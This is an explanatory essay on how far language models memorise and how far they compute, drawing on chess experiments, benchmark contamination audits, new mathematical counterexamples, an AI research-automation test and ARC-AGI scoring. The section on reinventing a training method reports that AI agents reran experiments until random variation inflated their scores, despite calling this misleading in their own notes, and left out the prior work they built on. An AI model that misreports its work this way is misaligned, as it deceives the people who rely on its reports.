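The model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It also gained 3.0 points on a programming test and 2.4 on a test of competition mathematics. On a test of finding several items in a long text, its score rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

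Surprisingly, the lookup table helps more with reasoning than with knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain that the early layers no longer have to reconstruct common phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. The table also frees attention to connect distant parts of a text. Its entries describe short phrases, not solutions to problems, so better reasoning scores don't mean that the model looked up more of its answers.

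Cheng and colleagues also varied how they divided the parameters that a model holds but doesn't use for a given token. The models did best with 20–25% of these parameters in the table and the rest in groups of neurons. They got worse when too much was in the table, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime". But when the researchers enlarged the table and kept the rest of the network fixed, the network's predictions kept improving. So extra storage helps as long as it doesn't replace the parts that compute. Engram saves the network steps, as larger stored chunks did in the adding tables described earlier, and the network can use those steps for something else.

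### Where the division breaks down

A passage that a model can recite is a fairly clear example of storing, and the rotation method for modular addition is a fairly clear example of computing. Many other abilities mix the two. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb".

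Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model recites a passage by piecing it together from similar texts that only partly overlap. Whether a network memorises also depends on its size. Pham found that larger image generators needed more training pictures before they began to generalise, so the same collection could lead a large network to memorise and a smaller one to generalise.

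Like the adding table, the arithmetic neurons combine storage and computation, since the model stores their rules but has to apply them to each new sum. It is more useful to ask how many cases each stored piece can help with than whether an answer is stored or computed. A memorised passage helps with only one case. A rule for results between 150 and 180 applies to about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000, and the formula for a slope works for any two points that don't lie on a vertical line. A model should do better on questions it wasn't trained on if its stored pieces cover more cases.

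Finding out what a language model stores and what it computes requires access to its parameters, and preferably its training data. Outsiders usually have neither for the leading commercial models, so they can judge what those models have stored only from the models' answers.

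## How models do when the answer cannot have been stored

Someone who sees only a model's answers can still test whether it relies on memory by choosing the questions. If the model does much worse on questions that were probably not in its training data than on equally difficult ones that were, memory must account for part of its success. This comparison is difficult to make because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, and unfamiliar questions are often harder.

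### A prediction about rare tasks

Tom Cunningham argues in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* that models succeed only at tasks similar enough to their training data. He reasons that models have more training data than people but generalise less well, and so predicts that they are bad at rare tasks.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) had already listed "task novelty" among the explanations for models' failures. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) points out that models can solve tasks they could not have memorised, but doubts that reasoning simply emerges as models get larger.

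Cunningham's theory is easier to test than most, because it predicts that models' scores will fall more than people's when tasks are rare. The test requires scores for both people and models on common and rare tasks. Suppose people's scores fall from 90% on common tasks to 80% on rare ones, while a model's fall from 90% to 50%. The rare tasks may be somewhat harder for everyone, but that would not explain why the model's score fell 30 points more than people's did.

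Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why models tend to fail at tasks that take people a long time. A long task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a rare one. If 5% of parts are rare, a task with 10 parts has a 60% chance of containing only common ones, and a task with 50 parts has an 8% chance. But a model that failed at random on 5% of all parts would fail just as often, so failure on long tasks is weak evidence for the theory.

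### Chess positions that nobody has played

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured half of this comparison, since they tested models but no people. They chose chess because they could estimate how familiar a position was without seeing a model's training data. For the study, first released in January 2026, they made three sets of 500 positions:

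- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Related positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the normal set-up. None of them was in the database, but they kept much of the usual structure.
- Scrambled positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The researchers described each position in a line of text and asked for the best move, without listing the legal ones. The chess program Stockfish measured how much the move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as being checkmated.

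| Model | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, related | Illegal moves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT figures come from moves written as two squares, such as e2e4, and the others from ordinary chess notation, but the pattern is the same in both. Claude's last figure is probably too high, because 200 of its 500 answers on scrambled positions hit a length limit. Excluding those answers, 54% of its moves were illegal.

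The legal moves got worse too. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns in familiar positions, 292 in related ones and 537 in scrambled ones. Without extended reasoning, no GPT model did better in scrambled positions than choosing legal moves at random.

When GPT-5 reasoned at moderate length before answering, its average loss per move, counting illegal moves, fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in related ones and 65% in scrambled ones. It made no illegal moves in the related positions, which is evidence against exact lookup. In scrambled positions it still lost an average of 299 centipawns a move, about the value of a knight or bishop.

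GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on each familiar position, 11,800 on each related one and 17,000 on each scrambled one. Pleiss and colleagues calculated that every thousand tokens reduced the loss by an average of 23% in familiar positions, but only 7% in related ones and 4% in scrambled ones. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

That conclusion doesn't follow. No loss can fall by more than 100%, so with 11,800 tokens even perfect play would have scored only 8.5% per thousand tokens. The figures are low partly because GPT-5 worked for longer on unfamiliar positions, as a person probably would.

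The researchers also report that progress is slowing in unfamiliar positions. The average loss in scrambled positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But this comparison leaves out extended reasoning, which reduced GPT-5's loss in the same positions by 65%. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

### Why so many moves were illegal

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who knows the rules may play worse in an unfamiliar position but should still make only legal moves.

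However, the scrambled positions tested the rule about check much more than the other sets did. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 3.4% of the related positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must end the threat to the king, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are illegal. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in the scrambled set, depending on the model.

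With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the scrambled positions with a check, but in only 0.9% of those without one. So it could nearly always work out how the pieces move on boards unlike any it was likely to have seen, but it had trouble with checks. The familiar set had only two positions with a check, too few to show whether it had the same trouble there. Familiarity still mattered for the other models. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves, excluding positions with a check, rose from 33% in related positions to 52% in scrambled ones.

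Tests of a smaller model suggest that a network can learn rules that carry over to unusual positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on more than 500 million chess positions, each labelled with a strong move. They removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

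On boards with these missing features, the model still made legal moves more than 97% of the time, and on boards with as many as fifteen white knights it did so 90% of the time. In puzzles from real games, it chose Stockfish's top move 71% of the time on ordinary boards and 68% on boards with the missing features, but only 2% on the boards full of knights. The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to almost any board, but its ability to choose good moves did not generalise as far.

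### Looking for leaked questions

Anyone can generate new chess positions, but many tests of language models use fixed lists of questions that are freely available online. A model's training data may therefore contain test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Researchers who can't search the training data have to look for indirect signs of it.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried several methods on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They sampled nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for each one. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% were contaminated.

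The researchers estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. But they calculated this figure by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by comparing accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. The search also can't show what any model trained on, because a question may be online but missing from the training data, or the data may include a copy that the search didn't find.

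They then tested six models' memories directly. They told a model which answer to a question was correct, hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to write it. Someone who knows the subject can answer the question, but usually can't know which wrong answers the examiners wrote. On average, the models reproduced 14% of the hidden options exactly. The researchers also hid a word in each question, and the models filled it in correctly 47% of the time.

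When the researchers included partial matches, they found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. That figure is probably too high, because they compared the models' accuracy at filling in missing words with that of random guesses from the whole vocabulary, and anyone who reads English can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. It is better evidence when a model reproduces a wrong option exactly, although some options, such as the next number in a series, are also easy to guess.

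DeepSeek-R1's results look unreliable. It answered only 29% of a sample of the original questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, and never reproduced a hidden word exactly. A fault in how Reddy M and Karmakar collected the model's answers seems more likely than the unusual form of memorisation they see in these results.

### Changing the wording

Another way to look for memorisation is to alter a question without changing the knowledge needed to answer it. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about a hundred MMLU questions, once in different words and once describing people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

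The models differed widely. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B did about 14 points worse on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o did 9 points better on the paraphrases it had written itself. The paper's results by subject imply an average drop of 11.5 points on the indirect versions, not 7. Each subject had only about 17 questions. Reddy M and Karmakar link the largest drops, in law and ethics, to contamination, but in their web search the group of subjects that includes law was slightly less contaminated than average.

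Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight models that write and analyse computer code on 19 collections of programming tasks. They changed each task in steps so small that a person would ignore them, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They reasoned that performance tends to collapse suddenly on memorised text and decline gradually on other text. In their demonstration, GPT-4o's ability to continue a Shakespeare poem fell sharply after slight changes, but its ability to continue a recent BBC article declined slowly.

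The model StarCoder had sensitivity scores as high as 0.8 on APPS, a collection of problems included in its training data, as the method should find if the model had memorised them. Scores were only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other collections of repair tasks. Scores were below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws under similar suspicion.

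Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may be generalising on the two suspected collections. Their results show that models have not necessarily memorised a test just because it is public. But as they acknowledge, a high score can also mean that a model doesn't know enough to solve the altered task. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model that does badly on the original task cannot do much worse on the altered one.

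The best-known altered test is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Many models scored lower on the new versions than on the published originals. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The results are now mostly of historical interest because they describe models from 2024 and earlier, but templates are still a good way to test for memorisation.

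### Harder, or only less familiar?

An obvious objection to altered questions is that they may be harder. The remark about small kiwis requires the solver to decide whether it matters, and larger numbers make a sum more difficult. An indirect description of a legal case may puzzle even a lawyer who has never seen the original question.

Templates offer a partial solution. A researcher can make fifty versions of a published problem that all need the same steps and use numbers of similar size. If a model consistently does better on published problems than on their other versions, extra difficulty can't explain the gap, and familiarity is the likely cause. Scrambled chess positions don't allow this comparison, because the features that make them strange, such as unusual groups of pieces and frequent checks, may also make them harder.

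People also do worse on unfamiliar material. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly, and Logan's volunteers became much slower when they had to count with new letters. A drop in a model's score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks an ability people have.

Pleiss and colleagues reply that people become slower on unfamiliar boards without breaking the rules. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which expert and novice chess players had to detect checks. Replacing the usual symbols with letters slowed the players down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This supports the reply only weakly, because the task was much simpler than choosing a move. The models also had to reconstruct a board from a line of text, so a fair comparison would give people the same text and no board. Pleiss and colleagues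 call for a study with people.

A company that plans to use a model on new work can rely on its score on altered questions, whether or not people would have done worse on them too. But testing Cunningham's theory that rarity hurts models more than people requires comparing the two on the same material, and neither the chess study nor the audits of MMLU and coding tests did that.

### Problems nobody had solved

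Open problems also rule out stored answers, because the training data can't contain a solution nobody has found. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

The conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points form four such pairs if they are the corners of a unit square, but five if they are the corners of two unit-sided equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*. More precisely, the number should stay below *n*^(1 + *ε*) for every fixed *ε* greater than zero, once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that this is false for some *ε*.

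Two months later, a model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. If a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches space around a point, is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that such a map also sends distant points to different places. String wound around a reel shows how this could fail in general. Neighbouring bits of string lie next to each other on the reel, but a later turn can cover an earlier one.

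Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives a map in three dimensions that refutes the conjecture. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point whose coordinates are

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows basic calculus can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

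Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a map of this kind with polynomials of degree seven, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must cancel, while each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes how its writer asked Claude soon afterwards what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. The post doesn't identify the version of Claude, but the reply shows that a model's stored knowledge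 can be out of date.

### Old techniques in a new combination

The models could not have retrieved these solutions whole from memory, and copying a similar case would not have been enough either. But they may have put the solutions together entirely from familiar pieces.

Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, which mathematicians worked out after the discovery, shows how this could be true. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. In the cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. Up to scaling, three different pairs give the same cubic, so multiplication sends distant inputs to the same output.

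Nearby inputs still give different outputs if the linear polynomial never shares a root with the quadratic. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial. A quantity called the resultant is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't.

The remaining step is to reduce the problem to three dimensions. With the right slice, the allowed pairs of polynomials form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it, though the algebra confirms it. Multiplying polynomials and using resultants are old techniques, but nobody had combined them in this way to refute the conjecture. The explanation doesn't establish that Fable followed the same route.

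The lookup table theory has trouble explaining this case. When mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for decades, the training data may contain plenty of related text but no solution to imitate. Cunningham could reply that Fable split a rare task into common ones, but then no proof could count against the theory, because every proof consists of steps that are familiar or follow from familiar ones. That reply also leaves out the hardest part, which was finding the right combination of steps among a vast number of useless ones.

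### What counts as having seen the answer

An unpublished solution can also reach a model or the people running it, as a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows. A famous prize problem concerns whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

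The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

These statements concern different routes the idea could have taken. Buckmaster's prompts might have entered the training data, or someone at OpenAI might have heard about the method and pointed the agents towards it. Or the agents might have reached the same method from published work. The finished proof would look the same in every case, and a proof checker can confirm that it is correct but can't show where its ideas came from. Searching the web for earlier copies can't find unpublished work. To settle the matter, an outsider would need OpenAI's training records, the agents' instructions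 and logs, and a record of what the company's staff knew.

The dispute also shows that exposure to an answer can be partial. Someone who hears that a method looks promising still has to carry it out, and here that took thousands of agents more than three days. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents may have done a lot of new work.

### Trying to reinvent a training method

Published successes don't show how often models fail, because nobody announces every problem a model couldn't solve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that sets the task beforehand. The test measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published but the model has never seen.

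The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, run experiments and report the results.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. The researchers lowered this to 15% after correcting for the slower training that Sol's method caused and excluding gains that fell outside the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye describe as a failure to improve performance.

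Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, though they identified this as misleading in their working notes. In their reports, they wrote little about the existing work they had based their methods on.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the models could not go beyond what they had stored, because newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Fable 5 scored below the original even when given the text of the paper.

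The low scores must therefore partly reflect difficulty in carrying out an idea, as well as in inventing one, since models that knew the right idea also had trouble. Stored knowledge of SDPO helped Astra, but it was not enough to do the task. The test covers only one invention so far, and nobody has measured how often a human team would find something as good with the same computing time.

A separate experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect had similar results. Its research agents, which also had no internet access, produced no fundamentally new method, and the components of their best results all resembled published ones. But the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results.

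Fable 5 also found the Jacobian counterexample, so the same model can succeed at one new problem and fail at another. One likely reason is that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly and exactly, so a system can discard bad combinations with little computation. A new training method takes hours of computing to test, and random variation can make a useless change look like an improvement. A mathematician also worked with Fable 5 on the Jacobian conjecture, whereas in Epoch AI's test the model had to judge without help which results were reliable.

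## ARC-AGI, a test built to resist memorisation

Mathematical discoveries are too rare and too varied to be used for scoring models. In 2019, François Chollet designed a test that can be used this way, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. It consists of small puzzles that should be new to both the test-taker and its developers. The test follows from his definition of intelligence, which takes into account how a system got its skill as well as how much it has.

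### Skill for a given amount of preparation

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it has had. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over many tasks and gives some of them more weight than others.

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty, but not skill, by program length. He starts with the shortest program that does a task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system could supply before any practice. Experience is the share that practice could supply, added up step by step, so a slow learner who needs the same lesson ten times counts as having more experience than someone who needs it once. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining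 the system's starting knowledge with the shortest program that handles all the practice cases.

Suppose two systems learn a card game and both win 80% of their matches. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1 for each, but the first system's experience is 0.3 and the second's is 1.5. The first scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25. A test that measured only the win rate would rate them as equal.

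Block's conversation machine scores zero on this definition because it starts with every reply it will need, which makes the generalisation difficulty zero. A calculator with a built-in method for addition also scores zero at addition. The formula therefore distinguishes what a system already has, whether stored answers or stored methods, from what it can still learn.

Chollet doesn't regard storing cases as unintelligent, either. In one of his examples, a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both cases but fails when −0.1 is also true. A program that stores both cases and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly.

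Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every task. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle comes with very few examples.

### From puzzles to games

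An ARC-AGI puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input, with every cell correct. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours, 0 for an empty cell and a slash between rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 2 0 0 / 3 0 0 0 | 1 2 2 1 / 3 0 0 3 |
| Example | 4 0 0 0 / 5 6 0 0 | 4 0 0 4 / 5 6 6 5 |
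| Test | 7 8 0 0 / 0 2 0 0 | ? |

The right half mirrors the left, so the answer is 7 8 8 7 / 0 2 2 0. Copying the output of a similar example would give the wrong colours. Most people already know what a mirror image is, but they have to pick that idea out from other familiar ones, such as repeating, rotating or counting.

The first version had 1,000 puzzles, including 200 that Chollet kept private. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The second version, released in March 2025, used the same format but required more steps of reasoning. People took an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version.

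The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the test and divides it into three sets. Anyone can see the public set. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models. This requires sending the questions to the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the private set for competitions in which programs run offline. Academic researchers can usually use only the public set, as *Schema* (2026) did.

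The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced puzzles with games in March 2026. The foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

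To show why public scores prove little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. It works by exact lookup, so it has nothing to replay in a hidden game.

### How the games are scored

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official formula for a completed level:

score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

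Ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The foundation ranks those who finish a level by their number of actions and compares AI systems with the person in the middle. If that person took 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, earns a quarter of the credit for those levels. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15, or 10%. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low.

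A score of 100% is also higher than most people achieve. The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The score counts only actions in the game. A system can think for any length of time between moves, and the score does not adjust for what it learned in training. In terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures experience during the game but leaves out priors.

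### From under 1% to 100%

Language models did badly on the first version for years, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to Chollet's results, quoted in Willison (2024).

The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the second version's private puzzles. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Three other teams passed 85%. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

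Scores on the third version depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can keep and which tools it can use. A harness can also organise the model's planning and set how often the model is called, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations.

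The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Newer models did no better that spring, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show. The table gives the main results on the semi-private games in 2026, with Faisal's figures for the Standard harness in November:

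| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Basic prompt, no tools | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness at the time | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |

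Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56% on the private games. Competitors worked under much tighter limits, with one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The team had won an interim prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code.

GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. This looks much more like building a method from familiar parts than finding a stored solution.

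### Remembering the game in progress

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so OpenAI investigated its low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

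OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the earlier reasoning and summarising old material (called compaction) instead of dropping it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol no longer had to work out the game from the beginning before each move.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it ran this test only on the easier public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents Sol's 38.3% as a win over Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 got its score on the semi-private games. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If that ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5.

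The effect itself seems real, since ARC Prize later found a large gap in scores between its two harnesses on the semi-private games. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98% at both effort levels.

So a test meant to exclude answers stored before the game still depends heavily on memory of what happens during it. The adapter preserves what the model works out as it plays. A player uses up actions to learn what each key does, and a player who forgets has to use more to relearn it. Keeping a running total in a long addition relies on the same kind of memory.

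The amount of past experience Sol had stored can't explain its improvement, though defenders of the all-learning reading could still say that memory made the difference. OpenAI's settings nearly tripled Sol's score without giving it extra experience of other games or changing the knowledge in its parameters.

A harness can also bring in outside knowledge. In early tests, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with a few public games in mind. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly measure their designers' intelligence, and at first it refused to use any for official scores.

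Chollet drew the line differently after OpenAI's experiment. The Decoder reports that he considers settings fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He admitted that comparisons could be unequal if companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. This seems reasonable, because keeping a model's own reasoning helps with any long task, whereas a hint about how a particular kind of game works helps only with that kind.

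### Could any score disprove memorisation?

In 2024, Chollet told Patel he doubted that a language model would reach 80% on the first version within a year. If one did so after training on millions or billions of similar puzzles, he said, "You're still using memorization." He meant that the model would have trained on so many kinds of puzzle that almost any new one would overlap with something in its training. The hidden puzzles would still be new, so the model couldn't simply look up the answers.

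This is partly true, since knowing the common rules also helps people on tests of fluid intelligence. The foundation describes how a company could give a model this kind of advantage by asking it to invent puzzles and solve them, checking the solutions, training it on the reasoning that worked, and repeating the process millions of times.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not companies intended it. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much that material helped, since the colour code doesn't help with recognising a mirror image, for example.

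The memorisation charge has the same weakness as the lookup table theory of language models, because nobody has said how similar a practice puzzle must be to a test puzzle for a correct answer to count as memorisation. If a puzzle counts as new only when a model fails it, the charge is true by definition.

Chollet himself has not treated it that way. He told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. Six months later, o3's results changed his mind at least partly. He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that GPT models never had, even though OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles.

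He also has a better defence. His definition is about how much skill a system gets from a given amount of preparation, so the charge can be tested by changing the preparation. If a model's score depends on practice with similar puzzles, it should fall sharply when developers train the same model without those puzzles. It should also fall on a new test that needs the same core knowledge but looks quite different.

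The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to the second of these experiments, and the early results supported Chollet's view. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI showed that part of the gap came from the harness, and part may have come from the games being harder. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Stored solutions to the public games can't explain that score, but OpenAI had known the format for more than five months and could have trained Astra on games it had made itself. The score therefore can't show whether Astra would have coped without that kind of practice.

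A fairer trial would use a model that finished training before anyone outside the foundation knew the format. Its developers would run it with a general-purpose harness, and the foundation would compare its results with those of first-time players. If the model did as well as the players, practice on imitations of the test could not explain its performance, and Chollet would have to give up the charge for tasks of that kind. He would have little reason to object to the trial, because his 2019 paper already requires that neither the system nor its developers know the tasks in advance.

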